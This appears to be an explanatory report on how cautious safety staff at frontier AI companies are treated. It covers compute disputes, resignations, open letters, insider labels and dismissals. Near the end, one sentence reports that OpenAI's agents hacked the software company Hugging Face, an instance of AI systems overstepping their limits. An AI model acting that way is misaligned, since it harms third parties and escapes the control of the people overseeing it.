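# How safety-minded staff at AI developers are perceived and treated by colleagues

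## Who presses for caution inside AI companies, and what colleagues call them

Safety-minded staff at AI developers are employees who press for slower releases, stronger testing or a slower pace of development, whether or not they work on a safety team. They work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which build the most capable general AI models. People who know these workplaces disagree about how colleagues treat them. Some say companies sideline cautious staff. Others say colleagues listen to the argument for caution and reject it on the merits. Still others think pay, contracts and career prospects matter more than colleagues' opinions. Much of the evidence is testimony from people with something at stake, including researchers who left in protest and executives who stayed. Reporters have covered OpenAI more closely than its rivals, so the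 most detailed accounts of internal quarrels concern that company.

### The jobs, and what an objection looks like

At a frontier AI company, researchers design and train the models, and product staff turn them into services for salespeople to sell. Safety staff test the models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to control it. Policy staff deal with governments and work on the rules that AI might need. The boundaries between these roles can shift. Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he first worked on safety testing methods and governance research. By the end, he focused exclusively on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

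The mix of people at OpenAI has changed too. After launching ChatGPT in late 2022, the company hired hundreds of people, many with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, according to Fortune (2024). Earlier recruits tended to come from AI research or AI safety circles, and they joined a noncommercial laboratory. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,500 in 2026, so a cautious researcher from the early days could now be in a much smaller minority without having changed her views.

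Pressing for caution is mostly office routine. A tester asks for more time: Meyer's report put the period that OpenAI staff had to test the safety of GPT-4o, a model the company launched in 2024, at nine days. A reviewer objects in a launch review, the stage at which a committee approves or blocks a release. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint safety committee of this kind, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a dispute over its decisions. In winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the GPT-4 model. Helen Toner, then a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. (An investigation into Altman's conduct concluded in March 2024 that it "did not mandate removal".)

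In 2019 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, argued in writing for the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. The clause committed the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to assist that rival. Tech Brew, summarising Amodei's notes, called the clause his top safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's investment that year.

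Open letters and petitions are rarer, and they make the dispute public. A group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public in June 2024, and a petition followed in July 2026. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted alongside the 2024 complaints that most employees seemed content and that plenty of people still wanted to work there. Staff also argue a good deal internally. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, often had to adjudicate between safety-first researchers and what Meyer called the "more gung-ho" commercial team.

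### Three kinds of worry

Outsiders often treat cautious staff as a single camp, but the people in it worry about different things.

Some fear that AI systems could escape human control and do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Many of them work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. The field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had written it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion, though she also said that the subject is now extremely popular with students. Some of the scepticism that alignment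 researchers meet at work therefore began among scientists with no product to sell, before the companies had commercial ambitions.

Staff in AI ethics or in trust and safety deal with harm that is already happening, such as biased output, abusive uses of a product, or violent and sexual material. People outside those teams have similar worries. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, had concluded that the company was breaking copyright law by the way it trained its models, and that chatbots did society more harm than good. OpenAI replied that it trains on publicly available data and that this is protected by fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

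Some engineers simply want more testing. Someone could think nine days was too short to test GPT-4o without having any opinion about extinction or copyright. The press mostly covers resignations and open letters, so these engineers appear in it less often and their numbers are hard to judge.

One person can belong to all three groups. When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that AI companies cut corners on problems ranging from biased and "hallucinated" output (false statements that a model presents as fact) to "catastrophic risks on the horizon". When GPT-4 was released in 2023, OpenAI's alignment team was working on ways to stop the model producing toxic speech and falsehoods, which are present harms. Yet Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that many of the team's members, including a growing contingent afraid of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival),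 were uncomfortable with the speed of the launch. Even so, a colleague who calls a trust-and-safety reviewer a "doomer" is probably wrong about what she believes.

### The "tribes" at OpenAI

The best-documented split inside a frontier company is OpenAI's, which predates ChatGPT. In a 2019 email to staff, which The Atlantic obtained and reported in November 2023, Altman called the company's internal divisions "tribes". The email is good evidence that the camps existed, because the chief executive wrote it at the time to the people concerned. The word "tribes" implies loyalty and separateness, but it is weak evidence of hostility and doesn't indicate which side had the better case.

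Hao explained the origin of the camps to Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*, on the day Altman returned to his post after the board had dismissed him. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but its research became too expensive for donations to fund, so it set up a profit-making company underneath the nonprofit. From then on it attracted both people who liked building and selling products and people who trusted the nonprofit to halt commercialisation if necessary. ChatGPT widened the split because both sides thought its success proved them right. The commercial side saw huge demand and wanted more launches, while the cautious side saw 100 million users doing unexpected and sometimes abusive things and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were on the commercial side, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was on the cautious side.

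Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for their article, a small share of the staff, but Victor, Palazzolo and Gardizy also reported a dispute in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*. Hao said in the same conversation that nobody outside yet knew why the board had acted, so the split may not fully explain the dismissal.

Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on far more interviews. Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, reports that Hao interviewed about 260 people, 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff and executives and another 40 from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Altman declined to speak to her. The book calls the camps "Boomers" and "Doomers". In a May 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao explained that Boomers think AGI will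 bring utopia and Doomers think it will destroy humanity. She said the two camps had fought "relentlessly and aggressively" over the course of OpenAI's history about how quickly to build and release the technology.

By Hao's account, boomers and doomers both believed that AGI was possible and close, and both concluded that they themselves should control it. Doomers at OpenAI were helping to build it. Hao has little sympathy for either camp. She calls the whole pursuit of AGI quasi-religious and complains that neither side could tell her exactly how its predicted future would come about. Many people in both camps would reject her judgement, but it suggests that she is unlikely to be biased towards the cautious staff.

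The names "doomer" and "boomer" were in use before Hao's book. In November 2023 The Economist, in *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, used them to divide companies across the industry. The doomers were the early movers, richer firms with proprietary models, while the boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. The article counted OpenAI among the early winners, so by its usage the company as a whole leaned towards the doomers. Hao's book places both groups inside OpenAI.

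### Doomer, decel, safetyist, EA

"Doomer" was first used in arguments about oil. Definitions that Barry Popik collected describe someone who expects dwindling oil supplies to cause a severe recession or depression, followed by a Malthusian catastrophe, in which population outruns the means to support it. Many doomers of that period were also survivalists. One of the definitions includes the accusation that their belief is faith-based, so the word was already used mockingly before people applied it to AI.

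In AI, "doomer" now means someone who thinks the technology may well cause a catastrophe, and the people it describes differ over whether to accept the word. Hao met researchers who called themselves doomers, and others who called themselves boomers. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word turns a belief into an identity. It argues that the label also creates "not-Doomers", and that people soon start defending their group when they should be weighing a probability. The post also notes that the word sounds like "boomer", as in the dismissive catchphrase "OK boomer".

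Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, had made "doomer" almost a slur. She said the word suggests a pessimist with no initiative, someone who would have kept everyone on the farm and forbidden the Industrial Revolution, and that it had worked extremely well as an insult in Washington policy debates. According to the episode's summary, "doomer" is Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, but technical safety research seems more insulated from the stigma, partly because prominent AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Sun also gathers material at parties and conferences, and she protects her sources, so her account is useful on the general mood but cannot establish what happens on a particular team.

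"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a term from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces e/acc to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. The investor Marc Andreessen promoted the outlook in a manifesto in October 2023. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account, describes e/acc's followers as dismissing critics as "doomers" or "decels". By July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) had defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other technologies are developing so fast that people should deliberately slow them down.

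People use "decel" loosely. The dictionary's example, from a TechCrunch article, applies it to people who signed a public call to pause work on AI more advanced than GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, still wanted to build new AI, but more carefully. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* extends the word to a politician. Few people seem to call themselves decels.

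"Safetyist" is much less well documented, and its first use is obscure. It means a person who puts safety first, usually with a hint that they overdo it. A similar term, "safetycel", appears in a 2023 survey of online labels by Studio Dirt, alongside doomers, decels and the "much-publicized EA community". One post quoted in the survey called the labels "pronouns for tech people", and even the people using them were often half joking.

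Unlike the other labels, "EA" is one that people chose for themselves. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by favouring tractable causes with large effects. It began with projects such as malaria nets and deworming, and now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants, with existential risk from AI among its chief concerns. Its donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. Transformer, whose main funder has strong ties to the movement, describes a small world in which safety researchers share offices, houses and romantic partners, and warns of groupthink. A colleague who calls someone "an EA" may be stating a fact, but the label can also imply that the person's worries come from their friends. Many cautious employees don't belong to the movement, so the label is inaccurate for them.

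Most of the documented name-calling took place in public. "Decel" and "safetycel" come from social media, manifestos and journalists writing about both. The evidence from inside companies is milder and consists of Altman's "tribes" and the names researchers gave themselves when they talked to Hao. Company staff read the same posts and go to the same parties as the rest of the industry, so the words have probably come up at work at least occasionally, but insults on X are poor evidence of what anyone said in a launch review.

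### Speaking up, and what it may cost

Four terms recur in arguments about what this treatment does to people.

Researchers call it "employee voice" when staff raise problems or suggestions with people who could act on them. For example, a tester might tell the head of product that a model needs two more weeks of checks.

Self-silencing means withholding a concern for fear of the consequences of raising it. For example, a tester might think a model needs two more weeks but keep quiet because she does not want to be known as an obstructionist.

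Retaliation is a penalty that someone suffers because they raised a concern. Her manager takes her off the project because she complained.

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they have seen someone else penalised. For example, if a company forces out an employee for objecting, her teammates may stop filing objections of their own.

A former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers before publication. He said researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should put time into a project at all. His request for anonymity shows that he feared retaliation, but doesn't establish that he suffered any. He attributed the unstarted projects to the prospect of wasted effort, so although they look like self-silencing,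 a company could produce the same result without punishing anyone.

Retaliation is harder to establish than the other three because it requires showing that the company acted because of the complaint. A company that dismisses an employee after a complaint may have had another reason, and it will usually say that it did. Even when the company was in the right, colleagues who see only the complaint and then the dismissal may conclude that it was retaliation and become reluctant to raise concerns themselves.

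## The view that cautious staff are sidelined

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said four months later that people there who concentrated on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). People who share his view usually say that cautious researchers keep their jobs and salaries but get too few chips for their experiments and too little time for their tests. They also say that managers make decisions without these researchers and then dissolve their teams, that communications departments delay their papers, and that praise and promotions go to people who ship products.

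A cautious employee might be sidelined because her colleagues look down on her, because her managers prefer to spend the money elsewhere, or because they heard her out and disagreed. Most of the testimony is about managers, and it often doesn't show which of these happened.

### Computing power

Safety experiments run on the same scarce chips that a company needs to train and sell its models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that share.

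OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

The promise was also badly defined. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That share would fit the most lenient of these readings, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year, when the bulk would have been due. In a later reply to US senators, the company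 described the pledge as a multi-year commitment to AI safety, without tying it to one team.

Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes his closing appeal to OpenAI's employees, in which he said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them. He probably would not have made this appeal if he had thought his colleagues despised his work. His complaint was about the leadership, which had won the argument over priorities and controlled the company's computer chips.

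Altman partly agreed with him, writing "he's right we have a lot more to do" in a post reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Altman and Greg Brockman then set out an approach that relied more on testing models already in development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. The Superalignment team existed to study those future systems. So the two sides also disagreed about which safety research was worth doing, and a manager who preferred testing could refuse the team chips and still think safety was important.

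A less innocent explanation is that the company was punishing the team for what its leader had done. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. However, another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, which weakens the case for retaliation. Figures on how often managers turned down other research teams' requests in the same months would help test this explanation, but OpenAI has not published them.

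### Decisions

Kokotajlo thought the turning point was November 2023, when three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats on OpenAI's board. "There was no turning back after that," he told Goldman. He said Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power", but acknowledged that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

The Atlantic's May 2025 adaptation of Hao's book has more direct evidence. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, it describes Altman, shortly before his dismissal, as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". The directors had already learned of a breach of protocols set by the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. If the account is accurate, the chief executive was bypassing the company's own reviewers, though he might have done so because he was in a hurry, not because he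 had a low opinion of them.

Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years, objected to Google's deal with the Pentagon because, he said, it had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google signed a deal without the limits he wanted, and in July 2026 he announced that he was leaving. The company says it still opposes the use of AI in domestic mass surveillance, and in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner says these commitments aren't binding. His managers overruled him, but the support for his petition makes hostility from his peers seem unlikely.

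For an October 2026 article, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese commentary on it by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, relays the complaint that leaders listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, since a manager who rejects a proposal may also listen to it politely first. Some of the eight left because they feared losing control of the technology or objected to military work, while others thought they could study unemployment better outside a company.

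Staff who stay may worry about losing the influence they have. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described employees who feared losing their say in key decisions if they spoke publicly, which implies they believed they still had a say.

### Test schedules

The best-known example of a compressed schedule is from 2024, when OpenAI staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. Two years later, David Robinson complained that the whole company worked that way. He left OpenAI in late September 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses serious risks from its models, and had overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches, roughly one every three and a half months.

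In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his explanation that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence approach safety with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping reactors or aircraft safe.

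Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he told Business Insider that his team was so busy building and testing systems that it had very little time for anything so ambitious, Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports. This may be the most believable account of sidelining from any of the witnesses, because it doesn't depend on anyone being hostile. A tester who always has another launch coming can't easily stop to argue that launches are too frequent. Managers set that pace, although a researcher who shares the company's confidence may not mind it.

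Robinson was well established at OpenAI. He wrote the reports it published with its launches and, by his own account, was one of its longest-serving employees. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention his exit would bring, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models more closely during training. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

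The Financial Times has reported on stress among safety researchers. Overwork of the kind Robinson describes could cause it, and so could isolation at work, but some of these researchers are frightened by the technology itself. Steven Adler, who led safety research for product launches at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years. He said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive until he could retire. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, also quotes him as saying he would miss many parts of the job. Adler blamed a race in which a company that wants to be careful feels pushed to keep up with rivals that cut corners, and he did not complain about how his colleagues had treated him. Stress is therefore poor evidence of sidelining unless the researchers also say what causes it.

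### Reorganisations and departures

When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Several safety leaders have left since. Miles Brundage, who led work on "AGI readiness", left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left a year later. By the time Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, Gizmodo was comparing the job to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created only in 2024 to help ensure that AGI would benefit humanity, according to a Platformer report that Memorandum summarises.

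Managers made these decisions, and at least one of them was reasonable to defend. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can object earlier, before a launch date is announced. But she may also lose a boss whose whole job is to request chips for her, as the Superalignment researchers did after Sutskever stopped working.

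Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so their projects outlasted the team, at least for a while. OpenAI has also grown nearly sixfold since November 2023, and few teams of any kind could have stayed the same through that growth. To show that OpenAI singled out safety staff, a critic would have to compare what happened to their teams with what happened to others.

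Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety, of whom about 16 remained in August 2024. His count didn't include people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Goldman named eight who had left after Sutskever and Leike did, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and thought people were "sort of individually giving up", but he had left in April himself and couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial. In May 2024 it had set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations on all its projects, and that August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

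Other departures from OpenAI that year had more to do with its direction. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, said he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". He had concluded that the company was putting profit ahead of safety, Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Rosie Campbell wrote in her farewell message that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. Like Leike, she tried to persuade the colleagues she was leaving. According to Futurism, she asked them to take seriously the possibility that the current approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems.

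Anthropic, which has a better reputation for caution, lost a prominent safety researcher in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma had joined in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. In a public letter, he wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions" (The New Indian Express). He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026).

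It is unclear what Sharma's letter is evidence of. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He described pressures from society as well as from inside organisations, and saw peril in several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He planned to study poetry. He may have lost arguments about priorities, but in the letter he doesn't accuse any manager of overruling him or any colleague of mocking him, and he includes himself when he writes of "our values" and "our actions".

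Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that it would eventually break its promises about how advertising would work. Her dispute was about a business decision, but commentators often count her departure and Sharma's as part of one safety exodus, which makes departing employees' accounts look more uniform than they are.

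xAI was also losing people that week. Two co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other and at least five other employees announced that they were going, according to Future Humanism, whose article attributes the week's resignations across the industry to ethical concerns. The Verge reported criticism of the company's safety function by former xAI staff that month. Their criticism concerned the way xAI's leaders ran the company. An engineer there could have respected a colleague who asked for more tests and still have worked for leaders who didn't want them. The departures themselves are weaker evidence, since co-founders are unlikely victims of sidelining.

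### Prestige and promotion

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published video interviews in September 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Reuters reported that interviewees complained that the companies celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. This complaint is about status at work, so it bears more directly on colleagues' opinions than anything Leike or Robinson said.

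The complaint that cautious staff are sidelined is plausible, but it doesn't show that their colleagues hold them in contempt. A launch gives everyone something to celebrate. When a tester persuades a company to delay one, there is usually nothing to announce, and if she was right, the harm never happens. Engineers could think highly of her and still celebrate only the people who build the models.

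Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. Only one of the 12 interviewees came from Anthropic, and he had left. Palisade also broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

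Yet some of the people in the videos still had their jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Both spoke under their own names. Two years earlier, Nanda had also signed a public letter criticising AI companies, and he still worked at Google DeepMind. An established researcher can evidently say such things and keep his position, at least there, though a new recruit might be less confident of it.

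In the New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarises, Altman said his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." That reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers work on. Altman's preferences matter more, because ambitious employees notice what their chief executive values and may choose their projects accordingly.

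One colleague's response to Robinson suggests that some kinds of caution earn more respect than others. Robinson had just denounced their employer in public, yet Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, called him "sober and thoughtful" and said the core of his criticism was correct. Achiam also made a point of saying that Robinson had not brought an ideological lens to the work or arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, and that he was not, as far as Achiam knew, an effective altruist. This implies that colleagues might have received the same criticism less warmly from an effective altruist, which would be a mild prejudice.

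Kokotajlo described a similar pressure in 2024, when he warned those who remained at OpenAI against groupthink. He said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. This can happen without anyone being rude, and it becomes more likely as product staff outnumber safety researchers.

The claim that cautious staff are promoted more slowly has the least support. Cautious researchers have held senior posts. Sutskever, for example, was chief scientist, although he lost his influence after he voted against Altman. The companies could use their records to compare how quickly they promote safety researchers and people of similar experience who build models, but none has published such a comparison.

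### Publishing and the "Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo said there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The anonymous former employee who spoke to Transformer made a similar complaint about an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers.

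Kokotajlo named nobody whom OpenAI had punished for a paper, so the term doesn't strictly fit. He described something closer to gatekeeping by managers, who may have had ordinary commercial motives. A communications department would probably also object to a paper that gave away trade secrets or embarrassed a customer. But research on how a company's technology might cause a catastrophe is especially likely to embarrass the company, so even a rule that applied equally to everyone would restrict the people studying risk the most.

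The restrictions were not total, at OpenAI or elsewhere. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. At Anthropic, whatever pressures Sharma felt didn't stop him from leading a study of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to find answers that might distort users' perceptions or reinforce harmful beliefs. His team found severe risks in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also found that users often rated the riskier exchanges more highly, which is an awkward result for a company that wants satisfied customers.

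On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, made their complaint public in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The named signatories included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Nanda. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

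The signatories argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they asked for four commitments:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested benefits from people who voice it.
- They should provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
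- They should support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff may raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Most of this concerns contracts, procedures and penalties, all of which managers control. Only the request for a culture of open criticism concerns how colleagues behave, and that request is mainly about permission to speak. The signatories had reason to focus on contracts, because OpenAI's exit terms had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity until Altman backed away from the policy in May 2024. Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million by refusing to sign, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Several people signed the letter anonymously, which shows that they feared some consequence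 of speaking, but it could have been a lawsuit or a lost job as easily as a colleague's scorn.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee that included members of its board. A hotline partly meets the second request, though how far depends on who answers it. It doesn't help an employee whose managers have already heard her concern and rejected it.

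### Witnesses who have left and staff who remain

Most of the named witnesses had resigned before they spoke. People who resign over a disagreement are likely to be those who felt it most strongly, and a researcher who argued for a delay and got one has no reason to publish a resignation letter. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both, and the same fear may partly explain the shortage of complaints from current staff.

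The departing staff hardly mention direct ridicule in these statements. They complain about leaders, budgets, launch dates and contracts, and several speak warmly of the people they worked with. They may be discreet about former colleagues, some of whom are still friends. But Leike and Robinson publicly accused a powerful company of recklessness, so if mockery had driven them out, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

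Current employees have recently become more outspoken, usually anonymously. In November 2026 Axios interviewed more than two dozen sources for a report on powerful unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays Axios's finding that multiple employees felt executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks" and might put profit first. These employees distrust management, as the leavers did, but have stayed. The report also describes arguments inside the companies over whether to release the models at all, which suggests that cautious staff were taking part in the discussion, whether or not they prevailed.

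Colleagues do not seem to have shunned cautious staff. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a Straits Times article with reporting by The New York Times, says that some staff across the industry were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees. Geo News (2026) reported that they were dismissed for mishandling sensitive information.

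## The view that colleagues listen and disagree for good reasons

Tomek Korbak was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. On 11 September 2026, while he still worked there, he wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, people were speculating at the time about why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke so freely.

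Others who have worked at AI companies agree that dissent there is normal and often welcome. Some also say that cautious staff lose arguments because their case is weak, or because colleagues have stopped trusting them. If that is right, a company can refuse to slow a launch without being unfair to the person who asked.

### Criticism under real names

Korbak's post was one of several. The day before, his colleague Mikita Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a similar figure for the next decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, The Irish Times reported.

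Better evidence comes from three researchers who had reason to criticise OpenAI. After the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, they published a letter disputing its reasons. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that until the previous week "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. OpenAI denies that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. The three researchers doubt that, but both sides say staff could disagree openly before the dismissals.

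Connor Leahy thinks this openness was new. He is the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, and he said people had long been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist. He called the posts of September 2026 "a bit of a dam break". Leahy is a campaigner and an outsider, but the timing gives his view some support. Many of the posts came within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and if criticism had been routine, one resignation probably would not have prompted so much of it. However, staff also had something new to worry about, because OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face that July.

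Executives can also say they welcome debate when they don't. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, credits OpenAI with letting employees post freely for years, but argues that a company has to prove its tolerance by doing things that put it at some disadvantage. His test is whether speaking up harms a person's career. Nobody has published the pay and promotion figures needed to settle this.

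Staff may also find it easier to publish an opinion than a finding. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI after concluding that his team was drifting from real research towards acting as the company's propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then sent staff a memo, quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon wrote that he did not want the company to avoid "hard subjects". But because OpenAI itself puts AI into the world, he thought it should "build solutions" as well as publish research on the problems.

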